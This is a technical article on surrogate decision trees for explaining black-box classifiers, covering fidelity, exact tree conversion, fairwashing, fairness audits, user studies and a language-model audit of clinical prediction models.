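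The search starts from rectangular blocks of cells. A block with only one label needs a single leaf. For any other block, the algorithm tries each threshold that crosses it and adds the sizes of the smallest trees for the two parts. It stores each result because the same block can arise from many sequences of splits. This is easy with two features, but ten features with ten thresholds each give 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, cells.

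No shortcut is likely to work for all forests, because finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard. A logical formula made of *m* clauses, such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*", holds only if every clause holds. A forest can represent this formula with one small tree per clause, which votes "approve" if the clause holds, and *m* − 1 trees that always vote "refuse". The forest then approves an input exactly when all *m* clauses hold. The smallest equivalent tree is a single "refuse" leaf exactly when no input satisfies the formula, so finding that tree would settle whether the formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

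The exact tree can also be much larger than the forest. If 11 trees each test a different yes/no feature and vote according to the answer, the forest has 22 leaves in total, but the smallest single tree that reproduces its majority vote has 924. With 21 such trees, the numbers are 42 and 705,432. Exact conversion removes all sampling error, but the resulting tree may be too large to read.

### Predicting a tree from the weights

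*Explaining neural networks without access to training data* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2024) replaces sampling with a second neural network, called an I-Net. The I-Net takes the weights of the network to be explained as input and outputs a tree, with a feature and a threshold for each split and a class probability for each leaf.

To train an I-Net, Marton and colleagues generate many artificial datasets, train a network on each one, and collect the weights. The I-Net learns to turn each network's weights into a tree that agrees with the network on its training data. Once trained, the I-Net needs no data to explain a new network, and it always gives the same tree for the same weights.

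The table compares the fidelity of I-Nets on real test data with that of CART trees grown from 10,000 synthetic inputs. These inputs came from the same mix of distributions as the I-Nets' training data, from a uniform distribution, or from a normal distribution.

| Dataset | I-Net | Mixed distributions | Uniform | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 95.5% | 71.1% | 86.1% | 86.3% |
| Medical insurance | 82.7% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.8% |
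| Breast cancer (original) | 97.1% | 83.6% | 39.4% | 31.9% |
| Breast cancer (diagnostic) | 80.4% | 56.4% | 37.9% | 33.4% |
| Heart disease | 73.3% | 74.7% | 85.7% | 80.3% |
| Cervical cancer | 84.7% | 65.4% | 71.9% | 60.8% |
| Home loans | 100% | 77.1% | 96.9% | 59.8% |
| Credit card default | 75.8% | 69.2% | 74.8% | 34.3% |
| Mean | 86.2% | 73.2% | 72.8% | 59.7% |

The I-Net had the highest fidelity on six of the eight datasets. The generating distribution still matters, because the I-Net learns from artificial datasets. An earlier, less varied method of generating them gave a mean fidelity of only 50.7%.

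Sampling can go badly wrong, as it did with the credit card data. One tree grown from synthetic inputs began by predicting "no default" for any client whose payment in an earlier month exceeded 373,000, a condition that only six of 30,000 real clients met. The tree's fidelity was 25.3% on real clients but 82.7% on the synthetic inputs, and an investigator without real data would have seen only the higher figure.

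Most of the I-Net's 75.8% fidelity on the same data comes from class imbalance. The failed tree labelled nearly every real client "default" and agreed with the network on 25.3% of them, so the network must label about 75% "no default". A tree with a single "no default" leaf would therefore have a fidelity of about 74.7%, and the I-Net's tree closes only about 4% of the gap between that baseline and perfect fidelity. On the original breast cancer data, where a similar calculation puts the baseline at about 68%, the I-Net's tree closes about 91% of the gap.

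## What the shape of the tree does not show

A tree can match the classifier on every input and still mislead its reader. Fidelity measures how closely the tree's labels match the classifier's, but people also draw conclusions from the question at the top of the tree and the features that appear in it. Both can differ between two trees that give identical labels.

### The question at the top

A greedy learner chooses the first split because it separates the classes well in the sample, which depends partly on how common each condition is. The condition tested there is therefore not necessarily the one that most affects the classifier's output.

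Suppose a classifier approves applicants who meet two independent conditions, A and B. A share *p* of the sample meets A and a share *q* meets B. With two classes, Gini impurity simplifies to 2*a*(1 − *a*) at a node where the classifier approves a share *a* of applicants. After a split on A, everyone who fails A is refused, so that side is pure. The other side contains a share *p* of the applicants, and the classifier approves a share *q* of them. The same reasoning applies to B, so the weighted impurities are

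after a split on A: *p* × 2*q*(1 − *q*) = 2*pq*(1 − *q*)

after a split on B: *q* × 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2*pq*(1 − *p*)

The first is smaller whenever *p* is smaller than *q*, so the tree starts with the rarer condition.

In the original loan example, 30% of synthetic applicants had incomes above 70 and 50% had debts below 10, so the tree split on income first. If 60% have incomes above 70 instead, the remaining impurity is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30 after a split on income and 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.24 after a split on debt, so the tree splits on debt first. The classifier is the same in both cases, and both trees agree with it on every applicant.

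Importance scores do not settle which feature matters more. Gini importance adds up the impurity reductions from all the splits on a feature, weighted by the share of inputs that reach each split. Another way to measure importance is to replace each applicant's income with a random applicant's, query the classifier again, and count how many labels change. The table shows both measures for the loan classifier.

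| | 30% pass the income condition | 60% pass the income condition |
|---|---|---|
| First split | income | debt |
| Gini importance: income | 0.105 | 0.24 |
| Gini importance: debt | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Labels changed by redrawing income | 21% | 24% |
| Labels changed by redrawing debt | 15% | 30% |

In both samples, the feature in the second question has the higher Gini importance, but redrawing the feature in the first question changes more labels. On both measures, the feature that ranks higher in one sample ranks lower in the other. Whether income matters most to this classifier therefore depends on the population and the measure. For a refused applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 15, only debt matters.

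One advantage of redrawing is that measures based on it depend only on the labels a tree gives, so they are the same for all trees that give the same labels, as McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*. Gini importance can differ between such trees. In one of their tests, the correct label was "yes" only if ten yes/no conditions all held, and the data also contained two irrelevant features. Three trees grown with different random seeds gave identical labels, but the Gini importance of each feature varied widely between them, and one of the ten necessary conditions scored close to zero, much like the irrelevant features.

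The order of questions can also make a feature look indispensable. If the tree asks about income first, a reader who does not know an applicant's income cannot get past the first question, even if the applicant's debt is 15, which is enough to make the answer "refuse". McTavish and colleagues removed half of all feature values at random from four datasets. The remaining values determined the tree's label in 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as a reader could classify by following the path from the top.

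They rewrite the tree as a minimal list of rules. Both loan trees become "approve if income is above 70 and debt is below 10", which doesn't put either condition first. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, show that the rewriting method can take exponential time in the worst case, and can give the wrong answer about whether two trees are equivalent unless it meets two technical conditions. The running time should rarely matter for a tree small enough to read. Vidal and Ferry note that inspecting the leaves is enough if you only need to know whether two trees are equivalent. The trees differ if some input could reach a "refuse" leaf in one and an "approve" leaf in the other. Two trees with 16 leaves each have only 256 pairs of leaves to check.

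### Features that stand in for others

Suppose a bank's classifier approves everyone with more than 10 years of work, and all applicants have worked without a break since age 20. A tree with the single question "is age above 30?" then has 100% fidelity. Its reader would conclude that the bank discriminates by age, although the classifier ignores age. A reader could just as easily miss real age discrimination, because a tree that uses only years of work would match a classifier that uses only age.

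Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, use a similar example to prove that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can rely on a different feature from the classifier. In the example, two features always have the same value, and the classifier uses one while the surrogate uses the other. More data from the same population would not reveal the difference, because the two models agree on every input in it.

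Inputs that break the correlation do distinguish them. On the earlier uniform sample (ages 20 to 60 and 0 to 40 years of work, drawn independently), the age tree agrees with the classifier on only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of inputs, so a learner would choose years of work. Many of these synthetic applicants are impossible, but they can show which of two correlated features the classifier uses, something realistic inputs often cannot do.

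Independent sampling also limits how much a feature missing from the tree can matter to the classifier. Suppose gender is independent of the other features in the sample, both genders are equally common, and the tree does not use gender. The tree then gives an applicant the same label whichever gender is listed, so if switching the gender changes the classifier's label, the tree must disagree with the classifier on one of the two versions. The share of applicants whose label would change is therefore at most twice the tree's rate of disagreement with the classifier. At 97% fidelity, the limit is 6%. This limit does not apply when gender is correlated with other features, because the switched applicants may be of a kind that the fidelity test hardly covers.

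Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested how readers react to missing features. Their black box was a set of rules that used race and gender, among other features, to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. They explained it with three other rule sets, all with similar fidelity. Each of 41 law students saw either the black box or one of the three surrogates, then said whether they would trust the black box enough to deploy it.

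| Rules shown | Fidelity | Race and gender | Past jail terms and missed court dates | Students who trusted the black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The black box | 100% | used | not used | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | 97.3% | not used | not used | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | 98.9% | used | used | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | 98.2% | not used | used | 88% |

The percentages are rough because each row has only about ten students, but the gap between 10% and 70% is too large to put down to chance alone. The third surrogate left out two features that the black box used and included two that it did not, and neither difference could be detected from the surrogate's fidelity.

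A small tree also leaves out features because it has too few splits to include them all. In one of the simulations by Mairhöfer and colleagues, 50 of 100 yes/no features each had a small effect on the outcome. They required each leaf of their CART surrogate to hold at least 10% of the training examples, so the tree could have at most ten leaves and nine splits, and had to leave out at least 41 of the 50 features.

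Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 methods of explaining random forests and measured separately how closely each one matched the forest's predictions and its use of features. In a simulation where the outcome depended on an exclusive-or rule, RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best, but the features it used had low similarity to the forest's. Another method, which picks the most typical tree from the forest, came closest to the forest's use of features in all three classification simulations, but its predictions were the furthest from the forest's in two of the simulations with numerical outcomes. Close agreement with a black box's predictions is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate relies on the same features.

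### Equally faithful trees, different verdicts

Two trees with 95% fidelity can disagree with each other on up to 10% of inputs, because each may differ from the classifier on a different 5%. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) cites the corresponding limit for accuracy, which is that two models with 10% error can disagree on up to 20% of cases.

Much smaller differences can reverse a verdict on fairness. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80 percent rule" for hiring says that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose an auditor applies this rule to a classifier that approves 50% of group A and 38% of group B. The ratio is 76%, so the classifier fails. A tree with 98% fidelity in each group could wrongly refuse 2% of group A and wrongly approve 2% of group B. It would then approve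 48% and 40%, a ratio of 83%, and pass. A tree with the same fidelity but the opposite errors would approve 52% and 36%, a ratio of 69%.

There are usually many trees to choose from. On four datasets, McTavish and colleagues scored trees by their error rate plus 0.01 per leaf, then counted all the trees with at most three levels that came within 0.02 of the best score. One dataset concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending.

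| Dataset | Near-best trees | Without splits whose two leaves give the same label | Trees that give different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Accepting a coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Most of the near-best trees are duplicates, but even the smallest set contains 55 different classifiers. McTavish and colleagues trained the trees on real outcomes. The counts would differ for trees trained on a black box's labels, but the same method could produce them.

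Studies have measured how much conclusions about fairness can vary among equally accurate models. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) examined logistic regressions on age and number of past offences whose training loss was within 1% of COMPAS's. The table shows the range of gaps in average predicted risk between black and white defendants across these models. A positive number means the average was higher for black defendants.

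| Defendants compared | Smallest gap | Largest gap | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

For all defendants, some models in the range assign higher average risk to white defendants and others to black defendants. COMPAS's gap lies outside the range on all three measures, so all these models would understate it. The models predict reoffending and do not imitate COMPAS, so these are not the ranges for high-fidelity surrogates. But they show that models with similar overall performance can have very different gaps between groups.

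Langlade and colleagues found a similar spread in two kinds of readable model, scoring systems (which add up points for each feature) and decision diagrams. Among models that lost less than 1% of the best possible training accuracy, some strongly favoured a protected group and others put it at a clear disadvantage. Limiting model size narrowed this range. A very small tree may therefore leave less room for choice, although it usually has lower fidelity too.

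Whoever chooses which surrogate to publish can use this freedom to make a classifier look fairer than it is. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) report logistic-regression surrogates that had less than half the black box's disparity but still had fidelity above 92% on income data, 96% on marketing data, 81% on reoffending data and 90% on credit data.

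### Checks on the classifier itself

An investigator who can query the classifier doesn't have to rely on a tree to answer questions about it. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested a language model on 32 clinical models, some with planted flaws. An audit through queries alone took a median of 16 minutes. The language model's surrogates fitted the clinical models better than a human analyst's in 28 of the 32 cases. For two neural networks without planted flaws, access to the weights raised the average R² only from 0.947 to 0.951. These comparisons measure fidelity, so they do not show that queries reveal every flaw.

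The investigator should choose the generating distribution, the tree size and the random seed before seeing any tree, and publish them with the result. Other people can then repeat the procedure and vary it. If they raise the share of high incomes from 30% to 60% and the question about debt moves to the top of the tree, they know the order of the questions came from the sample.

Repeating the procedure cannot show why someone chose those settings, or whether they tried others first. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* about explanations that describe what would have reversed a decision. In their experiments, legitimate choices of method often changed the explanations more than deliberate selection did, so even an auditor with full access to the procedure could struggle to detect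 selection. They recommend standard procedures over attempts to detect manipulation afterwards. For a surrogate tree, the auditor, rather than the bank, could set the distribution used to generate the data. But publishing that distribution would not solve the problem of substitute features if those features are correlated in it.

Hinns and colleagues give the example of a woman whose loan application a bank refuses. The bank correctly explains that it would have accepted her with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. But it would also have accepted an otherwise identical application from a man. Submitting her application again with only the gender changed reveals this, whether or not the explanation mentions gender.

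If changing only one feature changes an applicant's label, a deterministic classifier must use that feature. Unchanged labels are weaker evidence that it doesn't. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants gets a different label, the share of applicants whose label would change is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for that population and that change. A numerical feature needs to be tested at several new values, because moving an income from 40 to 60 would not reveal a threshold at 70.

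Changing one feature can also miss its effect when another feature duplicates it. If a classifier refuses anyone who is over 65 or receives a pension, changing a 70-year-old pensioner's age to 40 does not change the refusal. The investigator would have to change both features together. The check cannot detect indirect effects either. A classifier might ignore gender but require 10 years of unbroken work, which fewer women may have if they take more career breaks. Popoola and Sheppard describe a stricter standard, counterfactual fairness, which requires the label to stay the same when the protected feature and everything it influences change. Applying it here requires a causal model of how gender affects work history, which queries to the classifier cannot provide.

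The investigator can also compare outcome rates directly, by running the classifier on real applicants and subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's. This measures the combined effect of all the features, including substitutes, without errors from a surrogate. It does not explain why the rates differ, and a classifier can treat the groups differently even when their rates are equal. The next table gives three invented classifiers. For the first two, income is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 and debt between 0 and 20 in both groups, and the two are independent of each other.

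| Rule for approval | Group A approved | Group B approved | Labels changed by switching the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: income above 50. B: debt below 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A: income above 50. B: income above 70 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Both: more than 10 years of work, which 60% of A and 40% of B have | 60% | 40% | 0% |

An auditor needs to compare the groups' approval rates and also check whether switching an applicant's group changes the decision. The first classifier would pass the comparison of approval rates, although half of the applicants would get a different answer if they belonged to the other group. The third would pass the switching check, despite a gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates. Popoola and Sheppard argue that no explanation made after training from black-box access can certify that a classifier reasons fairly about all groups. A classifier that passes both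 checks could still be unfair in ways they can't detect.

The comparison also has to include the applicants the bank refused. In an experiment with 7,414 Australian loan applications and simulated outcomes, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* found that the gaps in predicted risk between disadvantaged and other regions looked smaller when the evaluation covered only funded loans. Some measures of fairness, such as the approval rate among people who would repay, require outcomes that nobody observes for refused applicants, so an investigator has to estimate them.

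Showing several trees helps readers recognise which parts of an explanation are arbitrary. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore several views of the bail classifier, only one trusted it. Six is too few for a reliable percentage, but the result is much closer to that of the students who saw the classifier itself than to the 70% and 88% who trusted it in the groups misled by a single surrogate.

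The trees should differ in substance. An investigator can compare their leaves to discard equivalent trees, and Mairhöfer and colleagues advise comparing surrogates with different structures. A few trees picked at random may still miss the extremes. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) shows that deliberately searching a set of equally accurate models finds much fairer models than drawing from it at random.

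Langlade and colleagues' method finds the smallest and largest gaps without listing every model. Vidal and Ferry note that optimisation methods for readable models can use a black box's labels in place of true outcomes, so an auditor could in principle compute the range of gaps among high-fidelity surrogates. If trees with at least 95% fidelity show gaps from 2 to 15 percentage points, the auditor cannot tell from them whether the classifier is fair, and should report the classifier's own gap. A narrow range is more reassuring about the gap, but it does not show which features the classifier uses, since all the trees may rely on the same substitute feature.

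## What readers learn from a surrogate tree

A tree with high fidelity teaches people little if they misread it. Researchers mostly judge explanations with computed measures such as fidelity and test them on readers much less often, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*

### A study with 46 graduate students

Bastani and colleagues tested whether data scientists could use a surrogate to check a model, with 46 graduate students who had a background in machine learning. The first black box was the researchers' random forest for diabetes risk. Each student answered five questions using a 31-node tree extracted from the forest, and five matching questions using a rule list. A rule list is a chain of "if, else if, else" rules in which the first rule that applies gives the answer. Students used the tree and the rule list in random order, and skipped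 any question they could not work out in a minute or two.

In one question, students had to say whether otherwise healthy patients over 50 who took no medication were at high risk. In another, they had to say which patients a hospital should target with a stop-smoking programme to reduce diabetes, which meant finding the part of the tree where smoking changed the label.

Students answered more accurately with the tree than with the rule list (p = 0.02), although the tree was much larger. On a question about patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the list. The list was harder because students had to notice that only its first three rules could apply to these patients. In a tree, the reader follows one path and can ignore the rest.

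For the second black box, the pole-balancing policy, the students compared a 15-node tree with a decision set, an unordered collection of if-then rules. Two of the three questions were about whether the policy had a certain symmetry, and the third was about what it would do in a given situation. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

These scores measure how well students understood the tree, but a student can read a tree correctly and still learn something false about the forest. Bastani and colleagues therefore queried the black boxes to answer the same questions. On the four diabetes questions they could check, the tree's answers matched the forest's every time and the rule list's matched three times. All the pole-balancing answers matched. These results are encouraging, but so few questions cannot establish how often readers learn something false from a tree.

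### A pattern that made no medical sense

The study's most useful finding came from reading the diabetes tree closely. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree labelled those with any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk and the rest as high risk.

A physician told the team that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes, but suggested that a doctor who recently saw a patient for a nail infection may also have advised them on preventing diabetes. Patients who had not seen a doctor may not have known they were at risk. The team then checked the records and found that, within this age and cholesterol group, diabetes was significantly more common among patients with no previous visit than among those with one. This supports the physician's explanation but does not prove it, since the records do not show what the doctors advised.

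If a hospital uses the forest to decide who needs preventive care, it could withdraw that care from patients whose risk is low only because they receive it.

A list of the forest's most important features would not have revealed the problem, because none of the features in this part of the tree was among the top 40. Abdominal pain, for example, had almost no correlation with high risk across all patients (+0.008) but a negative correlation among those over 50 with high cholesterol (−0.098).

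The forest was a poor model. Its F₁ score against the true diagnoses was 0.24, and labelling every patient as high risk would score about 0.21, since 11.8% of them had diabetes. But the pattern was also present in the patient data, and a similar one appeared in a tree for a second forest, which was trained on another healthcare provider's patients.

The pole-balancing tree also exposed a fault in the policy, whose choices depended on the cart's position on its track even though position should make no difference. Bastani and colleagues suspect this happened because every simulation started from a similar position, which let the policy use position as a substitute for speed. If so, the policy might fail when the cart starts somewhere else.

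### Other tests with readers

The choice of features can affect readers even when fidelity barely changes. In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) compared standard TREPAN with a version that prefers features linked to general concepts in an ontology, a formal description of how the concepts in a field relate to each other. The black boxes were neural networks that predicted loan decisions and heart disease, and 63 volunteers used the trees for three tasks.

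| Task | Standard TREPAN: correct, mean time | With ontology: correct, mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87%, 43 s | 94%, 24 s |
| Say whether a feature can affect the decision | 78%, 28 s | 90%, 21 s |
| Find an action that would change the decision | 49%, 117 s | 67%, 58 s |

The two versions had almost the same fidelity, at 92.8% and 92.6% for loans and 89.2% and 88.2% for heart disease. The better answers therefore came from trees that were easier to use, not from a closer match to the network. Larger trees led to more mistakes with either version.

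Volunteers using standard trees got about half the answers wrong on the third task, which is the one a refused applicant cares about. The general public might do worse, because the volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, 28 had a doctorate, and 47 already knew what a decision tree was.

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a surrogate tree helps people predict a black box's labels. Fifteen students guessed a neural network's label for 20 cases in each of three datasets. They guessed each label first without the tree and then with it.

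| Dataset | Correct without the tree | Correct with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% | 77.1% |
| House prices | 61.6% | 61.9% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% | 74.4% |

The tree helped students on two datasets and made no difference on the third. Some of the improvement may have come from guessing a second time, because no group guessed twice without a tree. Chen and colleagues also deliberately made the task awkward by first teaching the students guideline rules that differed from the network's behaviour. One student complained that extra bedrooms lowered a house's predicted price "when logically it should be high". A student who followed the tree on every case would have scored exactly the tree's fidelity on those cases, so unless fidelity was very low, many students must have misread the tree or overruled it.

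Another 28 students could edit their trees, and scored between 88% and 94% with the tree in view. However, their edits also changed the network whose outputs they were predicting.

People's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to what they have understood. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) showed 50 non-experts explanations of small trees that predicted heart disease. Most preferred an explanation of the whole tree to one covering a single patient. As the trees grew from 6 leaves to 9 or 10, participants made more errors about which features mattered, but did not rate the explanations as significantly harder to understand. These trees were the prediction models themselves, not surrogates, so readers can make such errors even when a tree has perfect fidelity.

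*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) found a similar mismatch among 231 participants, who predicted an agent's actions more accurately from trees than from written descriptions but preferred the descriptions.

A tree diagram may not be the best format either. According to *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022), Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people predicted a model's output significantly better from decision tables than from trees or rules. An investigator can turn a small tree into a table with one row per leaf, as Di Castro and Bertini do in their software. Their five expert testers read the rules correctly, but the test had no comparison group.

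Baer and colleagues varied how correct an explanation was. They showed 200 people graphs of a quantity changing over time, with highlighting meant to show which part a simulated classifier had used. The highlighting overlapped that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. People predicted the classifier's label less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used.

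The study suggests that small gains in fidelity may not improve understanding, and that people can correctly predict a classifier's output for the wrong reasons. It does not set a minimum fidelity for trees, because an overlap of 85% is not comparable to a tree fidelity of 85%.

### A blinded audit with planted flaws

A language model can also read a black box's answers. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, from November 2026, tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find faults in clinical models through queries alone. The researchers used data from the International Stroke Trial, with 25 facts about each patient. They trained four kinds of model to predict death within six months, and the same four kinds to predict death or dependency at six months. They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight models, for a total of 32.

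The researchers planted one flaw in each flawed copy. The copy predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The researchers measured these changes in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a risk *p*. For a typical subgroup flaw, they lowered the log-odds by 1, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. Its instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, but not which models had them.

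Its surrogates were formulas rather than trees. Each formula added up multiples of the inputs, terms that take effect only above a threshold, and products of two inputs. On average, the formulas differed from the models by 0.126 in log-odds, compared with 0.186 for a human analyst's formulas. For a patient at 50% risk, these differences are about 3 and 5 percentage points. But the formulas were longer than the analyst's, with a median of 128 terms against 42. The researchers acknowledge that no clinician could understand such a formula at a glance.

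GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). It found 23 of the 24 flaws in all three attempts and missed the other every time.

| Kind of model | Average surrogate error (log-odds) | Audits that found the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.010 | 15 of 18 |
| Explainable boosting machine (a sum of curves) | 0.085 | 18 of 18 |
| Boosted trees | 0.141 | 18 of 18 |
| Neural network | 0.269 | 18 of 18 |

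Higher fidelity was not associated with better flaw detection. The only flaw GPT-6 Astra missed was in a logistic regression, the kind of model its surrogates matched best. However, one missed flaw is too little evidence to conclude that fidelity makes no difference.

The missed flaw reversed the effect of a visual-spatial disorder, which 18% of patients had, and changed their log-odds by 0.58. A surrogate that gave the disorder its normal effect would have been wrong by about 0.10 on average. That is ten times the average error for the logistic regressions, so the surrogate probably contained the reversed effect. GPT-6 Astra apparently failed to recognise the reversal as a mistake, and recognising it takes medical knowledge rather than a more accurate formula.

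The audits also produced many false alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the reports that failed described something real but small, such as a minor step in a model built from trees, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. In 21 of 24 audits of models without planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra still listed at least one problem.

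A program written to detect such flaws found all 24. The comparison favours the program, because its programmers knew what kinds of flaw to expect and gave it a list of established risk factors. The result still shows that an investigator who already suspects a particular fault can test for it directly and may not need a surrogate.

Accurate surrogates also led to few medical discoveries, because they reproduce the noise a model has learned as well as the real relationships. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight clean models, such as an input that raised the risk for no known reason. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

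### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that nobody should rely on explanations of black boxes for important decisions. She reasons that if a surrogate sometimes disagrees with the black box, it is wrong about the black box in those cases. With 90% fidelity, it is wrong about one case in ten, and readers may not know which. If the surrogate always agrees, the owner could use it and discard the black box. Rudin concludes that developers should build readable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes.

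The first half of the argument is clearly right about individual decisions. A bank should not give a refused applicant reasons taken from the tree without checking that they also explain the classifier's decision in that case. The second half holds only if the tree that matches the classifier is small enough to read, and a tree that exactly copies even a simple forest can have hundreds of thousands of leaves.

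One reply is that the model may belong to someone else. An outside auditor has to find out what a bank's classifier does but cannot replace it, however good the alternative. This is a good reply for the auditor but not for the bank, which could replace the classifier. It also does not make the auditor's tree more faithful to the classifier.

Defenders of surrogates can also say that they use the tree only to look for faults in the classifier. An error in the tree then does little harm, because the investigator can check each suspected fault by querying the classifier. Bastani and colleagues, for example, confirmed that the nail-infection pattern was present in both the forest and the patient data.

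But a tree that shows no faults is weak evidence that the classifier has none. One of the flaws in the clinical audit reversed the effect of being unconscious, which changed the predictions for only 1% of patients. A small tree could omit that flaw and lose at most one percentage point of fidelity. The tree can also omit faults that affect many people, and Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that a high-fidelity surrogate can persuade people to trust a classifier they would reject if they saw its actual rules. The reply therefore works for investigators looking for faults, but not for a company that wants to show its classifier has none.

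The third reply is that a tree trained on regenerated data can be more accurate than one trained on the original labels, as TREPAN's trees were in comparison with C4.5's. Confalonieri and colleagues found the same with newer networks:

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Complexity score: C4.5 | Complexity score: TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.7% | 82.0% | 86.0% | 5.64 | 3.56 |
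| Loans | 86.0% | 80.5% | 82.4% | 5.90 | 2.89 |

TREPAN's trees were much simpler and slightly more accurate than C4.5's. The accuracy gains are uncertain, especially on the small heart disease dataset. C4.5 is also a weak baseline because it chooses splits greedily. A stronger test would compare TREPAN with a learner that searches for the best small tree, such as GOSDT, the newer algorithm that Sivaprasad and colleagues used.

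Even if the accuracy gains are real, they do not refute Rudin's argument. Someone who makes decisions with the more accurate tree is using a readable model, as she recommends, and the black box has only helped to train it. If they instead keep the network and use the tree to explain it, the explanation still disagrees with the network on about 11% of heart patients.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. In the heart data above, replacing the network with TREPAN's tree would lower accuracy by almost nine percentage points. There was no such loss among the stroke models in the clinical audit. The C statistic is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. For deaths among later patients, it was 0.794 for logistic regression, 0.792 for boosted trees and 0.789 for the neural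 network. A hospital would have gained nothing by choosing boosted trees or the neural network, so Rudin's advice was right for that problem.

### Images and text

A tree is readable only if it tests things people recognise, such as income or age. An image of 82 by 82 pixels has 6,724 brightness values, and a reader can't tell what the picture shows from whether pixel 3,000 is brighter than 0.4. If the object moves slightly to one side, different pixels matter. Words are easier to read, but testing whether a review contains "good" gives the same result for "good" and "not good".

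People may be unable to predict a text classifier's labels even when the words in an explanation are easy to read. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), 173 online workers guessed how classifiers would label reviews, then edited the reviews to make the classifiers less confident. None of the explanations improved the guesses, though none were trees. For BERT, a neural network that processes text, explanations of the model as a whole did help workers choose edits that lowered its confidence.

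A surrogate tree can have high fidelity on raw pixels if its splits are allowed to be hard to read. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* uses soft trees that weigh all the pixels at every split, so the reader has to interpret a blurry map of weights instead of a yes/no question. On handwritten digits, the tree trained on the network's outputs was 96.8% accurate and the network was 99.2% accurate, so they must have agreed on between 96% and 97.6% of the images.

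The alternative is to describe each input with a few named features, such as "has a beak", and build the tree on those. This makes inputs harder to generate. An investigator can easily choose the combination "beak, no wings", but the classifier can't label it without a picture with those features.

*LIMEtree* (2020) avoids the problem by explaining one photograph at a time. In one test, each photograph had three segments, each containing one object. Hiding or showing each segment gives 2³ = 8 versions of the photograph, and a tree with three levels of splits has eight leaves, enough to match the black box on every version. This perfect fidelity covers only those eight versions of one photograph. Twenty segments would give more than a million versions, and a small tree would not be guaranteed to match the black box on all of them.

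*SurroCBM* (2023) explains an image classifier as a whole. It first learns a small set of concepts from the images, then predicts the classifier's label with a tree of four layers and eight nodes. For one image of 82 by 82 pixels, two concepts were enough to explain the decision. But the concepts have numbers instead of names, so people have to work out what each one means from example images. Each node also tests a weighted sum of concepts, which is harder to read than a test of one concept. According to the paper, the tree can learn poor rules, depending on how its training starts.

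Errors in the features become errors in the explanation. Suppose a separate program detects each named feature, is right 95% of the time, and makes independent errors. The answers on a path with four questions are then all correct only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. In some of the other cases, the tree may still give the classifier's label, but for false reasons.

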